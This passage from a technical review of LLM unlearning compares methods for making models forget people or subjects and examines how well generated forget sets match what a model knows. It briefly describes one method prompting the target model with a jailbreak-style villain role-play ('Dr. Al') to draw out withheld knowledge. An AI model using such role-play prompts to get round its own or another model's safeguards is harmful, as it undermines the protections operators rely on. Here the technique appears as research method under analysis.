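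| AltPO, alternatives only | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.61 | 0.95 |

When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living, the model trained with NPO produced a string of word fragments. TOFU's standard scores hardly reflect this failure, so they make NPO look better than its answers are. After AltPO, the model said he was a well-known actor, which is false but does answer the question.

The last row is from a test where Mekala and colleagues trained the model on the alternatives without also making the true answer less likely. The model learned to say something else but kept nearly all its knowledge. Fine-tuning a model only on invented biographies would probably work poorly for the same reason.

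They also varied the number of alternatives. Forget quality was 0.06 with one alternative per question, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The model's confidence in its answers fell steadily, from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten. The retrained model's confidence was 0.89, so using many alternatives made the model less confident than one that had never learned the facts, much as averaging over 20 names flattened its predictions. Low confidence can't fully explain the differences in forget quality, since a single alternative matched the retrained model's confidence best and its truth ratios worst.

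Jin and colleagues' DPO on biographies, described earlier, is close to AltPO but has no retain term. Mekala and colleagues blame the missing term for the damage to neighbouring facts, because nothing stops the model from inventing answers about those too. This is plausible, but TOFU has no close neighbours to test it on. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* objects that the whole family of methods teaches models to state falsehoods.

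### Wrong answers with reasons

In *UnStar*, Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli (2024) add an explanation to each wrong answer. They start from one fact, such as that Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts, and have the model reword a question about it 20 ways. To get wrong answers, they prompt it only with "Generate 20 words to similar to this word" [sic]. If the model still answers a reworded question correctly, they tell it to replace the right answer with a new one and make the explanation "sound convincing". They fine-tune it on the question, the wrong answer and the explanation, then have it write trickier versions of the question.

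One filter checks that reworded questions stay close to the original in spelling and in meaning, which a small language model measures. A second filter rejects wrong answers that are too close to the right one. For example, it should reject "No, Varchi was from Italy" as a wrong answer to whether Varchi was Italian.

The printed samples suggest that these filters miss many flawed items. One question asks where Harry's "earning plant" is, and another contains a fragment of a web address. An early example does give a reason for its answer, saying that Harry studies at Ilvermorny because it was the leading wizarding school in North America. Most of the other explanations only restate an answer, as in "Harry studies education at Mystic School." In a table of five questions, four explanations name a different school from the one in the wrong answer beside them. Sinha and colleagues never trained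 without the explanations, so there is no evidence that they help.

UnStar can target a single fact. After training, the model names the Enchanted Academy or Mystic School as Harry's school, but still correctly identifies him as a fictional character and Ron and Hermione as his best friends. A model trained with the 2023 method named his best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". Someone who objects to a single claim about herself might prefer having only that claim removed to having everything about her removed.

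On WPU, UnStar scored 100 both for forgetting and for preserving other knowledge, on a scale where the best method in the comparison gets 100. It scored 83 for admitting ignorance, just below the averaged name replacement at 86. This is surprising because UnStar trains the model to give confident wrong answers. Liu and colleagues chose WPU's questions to suit Llama-2-7b-chat, but UnStar ran on Mistral 7B, so some of the apparent forgetting may involve facts that Mistral never learned.

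### When the model thinks aloud

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so a model may mention a birthplace in its reasoning and then decline to name it in its answer. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) therefore replaces both the reasoning and the answer. The target model first sees the question and the true answer and writes a false one. The false answer must change every fact, keep to the original length and avoid any hint of the truth. A second prompt labels the false answer "True Answer" and has the model write short, confident reasoning that leads to it.

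In one example, the task is to name an author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The true answer is Wei-Jun Chen, but the model replaces him with Shun-Lin Kao. The new reasoning includes a step to "confirm" Kao's birth date and credits him with books on leadership, so it reads just like a model recalling a fact. A retrained model would have no such memory, so this is still invention, and more elaborate than in AltPO.

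Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on the false answers and their reasoning. After that, the current model answers each question afresh in every round, and its reply becomes the rejected text. Li, Chen and Ding use SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of the text and needs no frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_t|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

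Here $y_c$ is the false reasoning and answer, $y_t$ is the model's latest reply, the bars denote length, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the false text should score higher than the reply. As with AltPO, training on the false text alone produced almost no forgetting.

Li, Chen and Ding tested the method on a version of TOFU that includes reasoning. Forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. These are the results for 20 authors:

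| Method | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| R²MU (scrambles internal activations) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CiPO | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

CiPO offers the best balance here, though R²MU removes more from the reasoning. The two zeros are suspect because the benchmark's own starting model had already collapsed, with 0 on GSM8K, an MMLU accuracy of 0.236 and a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 603. Li, Chen and Ding replaced it with one they trained and state that they used theirs throughout. But the figures are nearly the same after NPO (0, 0.236 and 612) and similar after refusal training (0, 0.233 and 508). Unlearning may have broken a working model in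 nearly the same way, or those runs may have started from the collapsed one, in which case the zeros are not evidence about either method.

A second experiment does not use that model. It uses 260 questions about real people, such as when Daniel Defoe was born, and randomly assigns half of them to the forget set. CiPO lowered accuracy on that half from 80% to 32%, while accuracy on the other half went from 79% to 81%. A leakage score for the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44, so the reasoning still reveals a good deal of the knowledge.

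*CUSE* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, draws on a related scheme in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The model writes an answer and is trained to match, at each word, the next-word probabilities of the copy, which has extra information in its prompt. This combines freshly generated answers, as in CiPO, with word-by-word targets, as in name replacement.

### Should the target model write the text itself?

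Li, Chen and Ding argue that training on false answers is more stable and efficient when the target model writes them, because they match its style and vocabulary. This is plausible, since a model that writes both the true and the false text has less chance to lower a DPO loss just by changing its style. But they don't compare the target model with an outside writer. The target model writes the false answers in all their tests, which remove the warm-up, the preference loss or the fresh replies.

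Mekala and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024. They had the plain Llama-2-7b model, which had never seen TOFU, write the alternative answers for AltPO. Forget quality was 0.71, against 0.74 when the target model wrote them. Model utility was 0.64 against 0.62, and sensible answers rose to 94%. Using the target model as the writer brought no visible advantage. However, the target model is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the two writers were closely related and had much the same style. The scores also come from the end of training, whereas the claim is about stability during training. A fairer test would use a writer from another model family and several runs for each writer.

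AltPO's advantage over "I don't know" is limited evidence that style matters. A stock refusal differs from the model's normal answers in length, content and variety as well as style, and any of these could explain the advantage.

CiPO's own training provides some evidence against the claim. Li, Chen and Ding found that applying the preference loss straight away gave small margins and unstable updates. They attribute this to the similar structure and distribution of the false and true texts, and added the warm-up for that reason. Matching the model's style may stop it from taking a shortcut, but it also makes the false and true texts harder for the preference loss to separate.

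## Do the generated biographies match what the model knows?

Gradient ascent and NPO make a text less likely whether or not it is true. To remove what a model knows about Stephen King, they have to be applied to text that contains what the model has stored about him. This differs from the truth because the model never learned many of the facts of King's life, and some of what it stored is wrong.

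When a model writes a biography, it also fills gaps with details it has not stored. Asking the same question repeatedly can help separate these details from stored errors. If the model's answer to where King grew up is always "Bangor", that answer belongs in the forget set even though it is wrong. But if the year it gives for *Carrie* changes nearly every time, it has stored no particular year, and making one of those years less likely does not remove any stored knowledge.

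### The King samples

Jin and colleagues print two biographies of King and six questions, all model-written, next to the opening of his Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia excerpt dates *Carrie* to 1974 but includes little about his family, so some of the corrections below rely on other well-known facts.

| What the model wrote | Where | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 21 September 1947 in Portland, Maine | Both biographies | Yes |
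| Grew up in Bangor | Both biographies | No, he went to school in Durham |
| Married to Tabitha Spruce since 1971 | First biography | Yes |
| Has four children | First biography | No, three |
| *Carrie* came out in 1973 | Second biography | No, 1974 |
| *Carrie* is a 1977 novel | A question | No, 1974 |
| A 1977 novel is about a haunted hotel in Maine | A question | The year is right for *The Shining*, but the hotel is in Colorado |

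The biographies get the outline of King's life right but some of the details wrong. Bangor appears in both and may be an error the model has stored, perhaps because King bought a house there in 1980. The two dates for *Carrie* disagree, so they look more like chance errors. Each still has a plausible source, since the publisher accepted the manuscript in 1973 and *The Shining* came out in 1977. Two biographies are too few to settle either case, and Jin and colleagues give no error rate for the full set.

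Gradient ascent on a wrong date could make the model more accurate. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1974, a probability of 50%, the wrong year, 1973, a probability of 30%, and all other years 20% between them. If training cuts 1973 to 5% and the other years keep their proportions, 1974 rises to 68%. Training on the sentence still contributes to unlearning, because it also makes the title *Carrie* less likely in a text about King.

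Omissions may matter more than errors. Jin and colleagues print thirteen of their direct and fill-in-the-blank questions about King, and the two printed biographies contain the answers to four or five of them. Neither biography mentions his pseudonym, Richard Bachman, or the story collection *Different Seasons*. The full set of biographies may contain more of the answers, because Jin and colleagues shortened these two for print and the model wrote many others.

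### Model-written text against Wikipedia

Jin and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on text from each person's Wikipedia page, and the ROUGE-L scores allow a direct comparison with the model's own biographies:

| Model | Training text | Targets | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| LLaMA3 | Generated | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA3 | Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| Phi-3 | None | 51.8 | 58.3 |
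| Phi-3 | Generated | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3 | Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |

On LLaMA3, unlearning with the generated biographies and with Wikipedia text removed about the same amount of knowledge about the targets, but Wikipedia text did nearly twice as much damage to neighbouring facts. On Phi-3, the generated biographies removed about three times as much and did somewhat more damage. This is surprising because GPT-4 wrote the test questions from Wikipedia passages about the targets, so Wikipedia text should have worked better if only coverage of the tested facts mattered.

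Jin and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that Wikipedia covers more about the person but also contains much irrelevant material. This fits the LLaMA3 result, because King's page lists films of his books, and gradient ascent on that page makes the film titles less likely along with the facts of his life. The second is that the model's own text is probably closer to what it has learned. This fits the result for Phi-3, a smaller model that has presumably learned less of what is on each page.

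However, they did not measure irrelevance or closeness to memory, and the training runs differed in other ways. The Wikipedia text was shorter, so they trained on it for four passes instead of three, and they chose the learning rate by a search. On LLaMA3, the Wikipedia run raised the model's loss on unrelated passages from 230.4 to 766.2, while the run on generated text left it at 231.0. The Wikipedia run changed the model much more, and this alone could explain the damage to neighbouring facts.

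The Phi-3 result is harder to explain that way. The Wikipedia run also raised Phi-3's loss on unrelated passages considerably (from 207.5 to 376.9), so weak training can't be why the score on the targets fell by less than ten points. The cause could be a mismatch between the Wikipedia text and what Phi-3 knows, or the difference in style between a chatty biography and an encyclopedia article.

### Facts left out and facts never learned

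Kim and colleagues taught a model facts about TOFU's invented authors, then tested what happens when the forget set doesn't match those facts. Facts missing from the forget set survived unlearning, and including facts the model had never learned did extra harm. The researchers explain both failures in terms of gradients.

One step of gradient ascent moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta$ times $g_F$, the gradient of the loss on the forget set $F$. For a small step, the loss on any other set $D$ then changes by approximately

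$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta \,\langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the two sets rely on the same parameters in the same way, the inner product is large, and forgetting one set damages the other. If the inner product is near zero, forgetting one set does little damage to the other.

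A made-up model with three parameters shows how this works. The first parameter matters only for the facts to be forgotten, the second only for facts about the same author that the request left out, and the third for answering questions in general. The gradients are $(4, 0, 1)$ for the requested facts, $(0, 4, 1)$ for the omitted ones and $(0, 0, 1)$ for facts about other authors. A fact the model never learned has no parameter of its own, so its gradient is $(0, 0, 6)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step raises the losses as follows:

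| Facts | Forget set has only requested facts | Half of it was never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0.17 | 0.115 |
| Omitted | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Other authors | 0.01 | 0.035 |

The model forgets the omitted facts no more than it forgets facts about other people. Adding material that the model never learned weakens the effect on the requested facts and more than triples the damage elsewhere.

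Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they recomputed the inner products at every step of real training. These are the average probabilities that the model gave to the right answers, at a point where both runs had removed about the same amount:

| Forget set | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Requested facts only | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
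| Requested facts plus as many never learned | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Facts the model never learned produce large gradients because the gradient on a word's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. This factor starts at 0.005 for a memorised answer with a probability of 0.995, and at 0.95 for an invented detail with a probability of 0.05. NPO doesn't remove this problem at first, because every passage starts with the full weight of 1, including those the model never knew.

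### How much of a generated forget set is new to the model?

Kim and colleagues next had the TOFU model write forget sets for 20 authors, and compared these sets with the 400 questions and answers the model had learned. Their own method is CONFS, short for "confession to forget set". In "free recall", they ask the model for as many questions and answers as it can produce.

| Forget set | Pairs | Never taught | Taught facts recovered | Rise in loss on other authors |
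|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 91% | 18% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 68% | 16% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 54% | 38% | 0.11 |

The loss on other authors was 0.45 before unlearning, so free recall did severe damage and CONFS did fairly mild damage. But even CONFS missed more than half of the taught facts, and more than half of its content had not been taught.

The RWKU-style set consists of questions and answers, not biographies, and many of the questions are open-ended, such as a request to summarise an author's style. Answers to these are likely to contain more invention than a short biography would, so 68% is not an error rate for biographies. The matching rule is also strict. The model was taught in one answer that Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, but two separate items connecting him with Dhaka and with Bangladesh do not count as a match. In over half the cases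 where CONFS seemed to miss a taught fact, it contained at least part of that fact. The precision scores in the same paper also imply slightly different shares for material never taught, 74% for the RWKU-style set and 57% for CONFS.

The RWKU-style set is also very repetitive. By those precision scores, about 1,000 of its 4,000 pairs match something the model had learned, but they cover only about 63 of the 400 taught facts, an average of about 16 pairs per covered fact.

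### Why celebrities may be different

The advantage of CONFS almost vanished on real people. Kim and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the first ten people in RWKU one at a time, using either the benchmark's own data or CONFS. With gradient ascent, the score on direct questions fell from 0.521 to 0.065 with the benchmark's data and to 0.060 with CONFS. The neighbour scores on direct questions were 0.347 and 0.354, respectively. With NPO, both sets gave 0.080 on the targets. Kim and colleagues describe CONFS as consistently better, but the differences on target and neighbour questions under these two methods are at most 0.007, and they report no repeated runs for these people.

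The exception was refusal tuning, which had no effect on direct questions with the benchmark's questions (0.525) but lowered the score to 0.368 with CONFS. The score on neighbouring facts was also lower with CONFS (0.488 against 0.529). The form of the questions may explain the difference. The benchmark's printed samples include "What controversies during Donald Trump's presidency had the greatest impact", whereas a CONFS question asks for his father's full name, which is much more like a test question.

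Much of the contrast between authors and celebrities may arise because the model has learned far fewer facts about the authors. TOFU teaches it 20 answers about each author, but the RWKU-style set has 200 pairs per author, so once the model has used what it learned, it can only repeat facts or make up new ones. It has learned far more than 200 facts about Donald Trump, so it can keep writing about him without running out of material.

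How the model learned the facts may also matter. It was fine-tuned for a few passes on each fact about an author, always as the answer to the same question. It may answer that question perfectly and still omit the fact when asked for everything it remembers. But Trump's family and career appear in many contexts in its training data, so a wide range of prompts can elicit those facts.

A third possibility is that the celebrity forget sets also contain many invented details, but that these do less harm there. Counting the facts in a set about Trump that the model never learned would require the model's training data.

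The model learned about the private woman with one Wikipedia article in pretraining, as it did about Trump, but it has few facts about her, as with the invented authors. If asked for 20 long biographies of her, it would probably repeat a few facts and make up the rest. Training on her actual article would have a similar problem, because most of it might also be new to the model. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2 could answer only about a quarter of the questions on people with little-read pages.

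### CONFS, step by step

CONFS tries to keep only what the model reliably repeats:

1. The target model gets a name and a request to recall everything it remembers, without speculating. It answers five times.
2. GPT-4o splits the answers into single facts. A claim that Trump has a degree in economics from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania becomes separate facts about the university, the degree and the subject.
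3. GPT-4o looks for facts that could lead to more. If an author wrote a certain book, it may propose asking for the year of publication. The target model gives the year or replies "UNKNOWN".
4. GPT-4o turns each fact into one or two questions.
5. The target model answers each question five more times. A smaller language model estimates how strongly each new answer contradicts the original one, and CONFS drops the fact if the average reaches 0.7.

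The last step made the largest difference. It cut the set from 757 pairs to 300 and raised the share that matched a taught fact from 23% to 43%. The share of taught facts recovered stayed at about 38%.

The threshold is lenient, though. Suppose the model first dates *Carrie* to 1973, then answers 1973, 1974, 1973, 1977 and 1974 in the check. Three of the five answers contradict the first, so the average is about 0.6 and the 1973 answer stays in the forget set. A stricter threshold of 0.5 would remove it. On TOFU, that threshold left 253 pairs, 46% of which matched, and recovered slightly fewer of the taught facts.

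A consistent answer can also be a guess. A model may call Wilhelm Wattenbach German every time because of his name alone, and CONFS would keep this guess as a memorised fact. Liu and colleagues used substitute names, and a similar method could filter out such guesses. A researcher could ask the same question about several invented people with German names and drop any answer that is equally common for them.

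When Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent with the CONFS set, ROUGE-L fell from 0.98 to 0.37 on the forgotten authors and from 0.98 to 0.85 on other authors. With the RWKU-style set, it fell to 0.59 and 0.38. Something other than the match must affect the results, because the 400 questions and answers the model had been taught matched its knowledge perfectly but gave 0.54 and 0.57, worse than CONFS on both measures.

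The amount of training is one possible explanation. The paper gives a single batch size and learning rate for all the TOFU sets and mentions no adjustment for their size. If each set got the same number of passes, the 4,000 RWKU-style pairs produced more than ten times as many updates as the 300 from CONFS. The free-recall set has 392 pairs, so comparing it with CONFS is fairer. Unlearning with free recall left the forgotten authors at 0.84 and the others at 0.78, so CONFS was clearly better at a similar size.

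Building the set takes about 4.1 minutes per author on one H200 graphics processor, and each unlearning run takes about ten minutes more. The consistency check takes up more than a third of the construction time. Replacing GPT-4o with a small open model barely changed the quality of the set, so a company could do all the work in-house without sending anyone's details to OpenAI.

### Following associations from a name

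Li and colleagues' method, MAGE, finds stored knowledge by following associations. They prompt the target model about a person ten times and extract the names, works and places from the answers. For real people, they keep whatever appears in at least two of the ten answers. They then prompt the model about the person again, adding each of these items as a cue, which may bring up things that the name alone did not. The result is a graph in which the link between two items is stronger the more often one brought up the other.

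MAGE then takes random walks through the graph from the person's name. The chance of moving from item $u$ to item $v$ is

$$p(v \mid u) \propto \frac{w(u,v)}{1 + \text{visits}(v)}$$

where $w$ is the strength of the link and the denominator counts how often earlier walks have been to $v$. Suppose Taylor Swift has links to *1989* (0.6), Kanye West (0.2) and Pennsylvania (0.2). If earlier walks have visited *1989* twice, West once and Pennsylvania never, the values become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so the next walk goes to them with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Strong memories get the most attention without crowding out the rest.

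For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the model writes a short statement and turns it into a question whose answer is the person. One such question is "Who released 'Blank Space' in 2014?", and the answer is Taylor Swift. Only the answer counts towards the training loss. MAGE also builds a set of neighbouring facts from walks that avoid the person.

Li and colleagues tested this on eight famous people with Llama-2-7b-chat, keeping the number of training steps roughly equal:

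| Source of the forget set | GA: targets | GA: neighbours | NPO: targets | NPO: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| RWKU, from Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o questions on Wikipedia pages | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Target model questions itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

With gradient ascent, MAGE removed more than the RWKU set did for the same damage to neighbouring facts. With NPO, it removed the most but also did the most damage. Having the model ask and answer its own questions achieved nothing, even though it kept only the answers it could verify. But Li and colleagues describe their RWKU set as based on Wikipedia and GPT-4, so this comparison does not test MAGE against biographies that the target model wrote.

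On two invented authors, MAGE was less successful than the original TOFU questions. Gradient ascent lowered ROUGE-L from 0.95 to 0.07 with the original questions, but only to 0.45 with MAGE, which was similar to self-questioning. In one author's profile, MAGE found the birth year, the genre, an award and some book titles, but missed the parents' occupations, which self-questioning found. MAGE looks for named things, so it naturally finds prizes before parents' jobs, though the jobs may matter more for a privacy request.

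Li and colleagues also tested whether errors in MAGE's questions affect forgetting. They used GPT-4 to label the questions as correct or incorrect, then trained on mixtures ranging from all incorrect to all correct. The mixture made almost no difference to forgetting. They take this as a sign that alignment with the model's memory may matter more than accuracy.

A simpler explanation is that the answer in MAGE is always the person's name, and only the answer enters the loss. A question that dates "Blank Space" to 2011 therefore still trains the model not to answer "Taylor Swift". In a biography, the training text includes the wrong date and any invented relatives and prizes, so the result is little evidence that errors in biographies are harmless.

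A famous person takes about 88 rounds of questions on average, and a TOFU author about 14. With up to ten questions per round, that is at most about 880 calls to the model for a famous person and 140 for a TOFU author. The difference again suggests that models have much less to write about the invented authors.

### A list of words to avoid

In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) use a list of names and terms that describe the person instead of passages of text. To build the list for their method, PURGE, they have the target model answer the questions that Jin and colleagues generated for refusal tuning. GPT-4 then lists candidates based on the questions and answers. The researchers check these manually and keep the 50 most descriptive.

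Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from how they compare. An answer earns 1 if it avoids everything on the list and 0 otherwise. Each reward is then compared with the group:

$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If one of four answers avoids the listed words, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. That answer gets a score of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while the other three each get −0.58 and become less likely. If all four mention a listed word, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A penalty for drifting from a reference copy helps protect the model's other abilities.

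Errors do much less harm here than in gradient ascent. If GPT-4 lists a film that the model never mentions, the item never affects a reward. A true but common word is more of a problem. If "Maine" were on King's list, the model would learn to avoid mentioning the state in every answer to a training question, including answers about neighbouring facts. The list also misses facts that the model expresses in other words.

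Zaradoukas and colleagues report "11% unlearning effectiveness" on RWKU with 98% of the model's original utility intact, so most of the knowledge apparently remained. They also report using up to 46 times fewer tokens per person than the leading methods, but this may count only the list of 50 items. Twenty biographies of 500 tokens total 10,000 tokens, and a forty-sixth of that is about 217, or roughly four tokens per item. The questions, the model's answers and the several answers per question during training would add to that.

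### Whole subjects, and who should write about them

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* aims to make a model forget a subject, such as biosecurity, rather than a person, and it uses a separate model to generate the data. GPT-4o-mini divides the subject into subfields and expands summaries of them into textbook chapters. The chapters cover the subject in an orderly way, but they reflect GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, and the target model may never have learned much of it.

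*From Domains to Instances* has the target model write the text instead, with a method called BiForget:

1. The model lists important points about the subject. For Harry Potter these include Lord Voldemort and the Philosopher's Stone.
2. It writes passages and answers questions about each point, with more and less random word choice.
3. The process stops when new text no longer adds variety, as measured by a model that compares meanings.
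4. A thousand prompts try to trick the model into writing what ordinary prompts missed, and another thousand ask for questions and answers, of which BiForget keeps those with few unlikely words.

The third step measures variety rather than truth, so a model could keep inventing material and appear to cover the subject well. The tricks in the fourth step make this worse. One is to tell the model that a villain called Dr. Al is explaining his plan. In the printed result, Harry Potter negotiates a contract with Dr. Al, who appears in none of the books. Part of what the model forgets by training on that scene is therefore a character from the prompt.

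The two approaches can be compared on a model that had been trained on the novels, using NPO with a term that protects other knowledge. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Forget set | Pieces of 128 tokens | Knowledge of the books | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, for comparison | None | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| The novels | 8,401 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Textbook style | 20,806 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| BiForget | 4,122 | 12.8 | 20.8 |

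BiForget used a fifth as much text as the textbook approach and preserved about twice as much other knowledge. All three runs still severely damaged the model and left it with less knowledge of the books than a model that had never trained on them.

On the biosecurity questions, ELM lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 71.1% to 60.2% with the textbook set and to 29.3% with BiForget, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 63.8 to 60.1 with the textbook set and to 57.3 with BiForget. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.3% with the textbook set, to 33.9% with BiForget and to 27.1% with the official set of real documents. *From Domains to Instances* attributes the poorer quality of BiForget's cybersecurity text to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject.

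*From Domains to Instances* also tries to show mathematically that the target model is the better choice for generating the text. If gradients change smoothly between similar texts, the error in the forgetting gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the generated text and the text the model should forget. The paper argues that the target model's text should be closer because that model trained on the original data, and concludes that using this text gives a smaller gradient error.

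That conclusion does not follow, even if the target model's text is closer, because a smaller upper limit on an error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The assumption that its text is closer also needs evidence. It is plausible for a model trained on the novels, but a model that has learned only a little about a private person may produce text further from her article than a careful outsider would.

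The experiment behind the claim compares Harry Potter texts generated by the target model, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. On a map that places texts by meaning, the target model's text was closest to the phrase "Harry Potter", at a distance of 14.9, compared with 18.0 and 19.7 for the other two. But the novels were at 36.4, so this measure evidently gives shorter distances for text about Harry Potter than for the text the model memorised. A more useful experiment would run the same unlearning method on equal amounts of text from each of the three models and compare what the target model forgets.

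## Does it matter if the text is worded differently from the training data?

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of particular words after other words, and its loss has no term for the facts those words express. A model trained this way on "King was born in Portland, Maine" becomes less likely to write "Portland" at that point in the sentence. It may still give Portland as King's birthplace in answer to a direct, fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice question.

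The biographies in RWKU don't read like an encyclopedia. Jin and colleagues print two about Stephen King. One begins "That game is afoot!" and ends "So, that's the story of the master of horror, Stephen King!" The other breaks off at "He currently resides in Maine and continues to". King's Wikipedia article begins with his full name and date of birth. The missing ending is probably harmless, because gradient ascent works on whatever words are there. The greeting and the sign-off are more wasteful, because they use up training without stating any fact about him. If the prompt forced the greeting, the model probably found it unlikely, and unlikely words produce the largest gradients.

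A biography like this matches the way a chat model talks to its users, but not necessarily the articles and books from which the model learned about King. CiPO's argument for self-written text is based on the first kind of match.

### How familiar do passages about King still look?

Membership inference uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the model was trained on it. Jin and colleagues collected about 31 passages on each target and 37 unrelated ones. If unlearning works, they expect the loss to be much higher on the passages about the target than on the unrelated ones.

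| Training | LLaMA3: target | LLaMA3: unrelated | Phi-3: target | Phi-3: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 226.7 | 230.4 | 205.6 | 207.5 |
| Gradient ascent, generated biographies | 258.6 | 231.0 | 294.8 | 223.5 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 1640.9 | 766.2 | 642.0 | 376.9 |
| NPO, generated biographies | 278.9 | 263.2 | 216.6 | 207.2 |
| Refusal tuning | 222.7 | 226.6 | 203.2 | 205.5 |

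The scores appear to be totals over passages of about 140 words. If so, LLaMA3 originally gave a typical word in a passage about the target a probability of about one in five. Gradient ascent lowered this to one in six when it used the generated biographies and to about one in 120,000 when it used Wikipedia text. Jin and colleagues conclude that almost all the methods trained on generated text fail the test.

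The comparison is weaker evidence against the generated biographies than it seems. The test passages may come from the same Wikipedia pages as the training text, in which case the Wikipedia run was tested on some of the sentences it had trained on. That run also made unrelated passages much less predictable. With the generated biographies, the loss rose by 31.9 on passages about the target and by only 0.6 on the others, so the effect was small but mostly limited to the target. The retrained model also wouldn't show one in 120,000, because a passage about King would be roughly as predictable to a model that had never read about him as one about any unfamiliar author. An attacker who saw a loss of 1640.9 could tell that somebody had tried to remove him.

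A larger increase in loss also didn't mean that more answers about the targets were removed. The Wikipedia text raised the loss much further than the generated biographies did on both models, but the two kinds of text removed about the same number of answers on LLaMA3, and the generated biographies removed far more on Phi-3.

A made-up model with three parameters shows how this can happen. One parameter matters for facts about King, one for chatty prose and one for encyclopedia prose. The gradient is $(3, 4, 0)$ for a generated biography, $(3, 0, 4)$ for King's Wikipedia article, $(0, 0, 4)$ for an unrelated encyclopedia passage and $(3, 0, 0)$ for a question about King. As before, one small step raises the loss on a text by the learning rate, here 0.01, times the inner product of the two gradients:

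| Trained on | King's article | Unrelated passage | Question about King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated biography | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| King's article | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

On LLaMA3, training on the article raises the loss on both passages more, but has no greater effect on the question. The extra loss comes from the model getting worse at encyclopedia prose. This explanation only holds if the unrelated passages are also encyclopedia prose, and Jin and colleagues don't say where they found them.

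### Blanks, lists and single letters

RWKU's fill-in-the-blank sentences come from Wikipedia, so they offer another check on style. Gradient ascent lowered LLaMA3's score on them from 85.9 to 40.7 with Wikipedia text and to 39.1 with the generated biographies. If wording mattered a great deal, the Wikipedia text should have had a clear advantage.

The format of the training text matters far more than its wording. Refusal tuning, which trains only on questions, left LLaMA3 able to complete most of the fill-in-the-blank prompts. Gradient ascent on the biographies lowered scores to similar levels on direct questions (31.6) and fill-in-the-blank prompts (39.1).

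Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, add two harder formats. One is multiple choice, where the answer is a letter such as "A" in place of "1947". The other asks the model to spell its answer one character at a time, which forces it to use different tokens from the ones it would normally write. They used 200 famous people and built on RWKU's pipeline. Their version of DPO prefers a refusal over the model's own answer. The table gives the percentage by which the probability of the right answer fell on Llama3, first for the targets and then for other subjects:

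| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Refusal tuning | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| DPO towards refusals | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO train on prose, and their effect carries over well to questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. The effect is much weaker when the answer consists of tokens that the training never made less likely. Ye and colleagues infer that these methods suppress surface tokens and leave the underlying knowledge in place.

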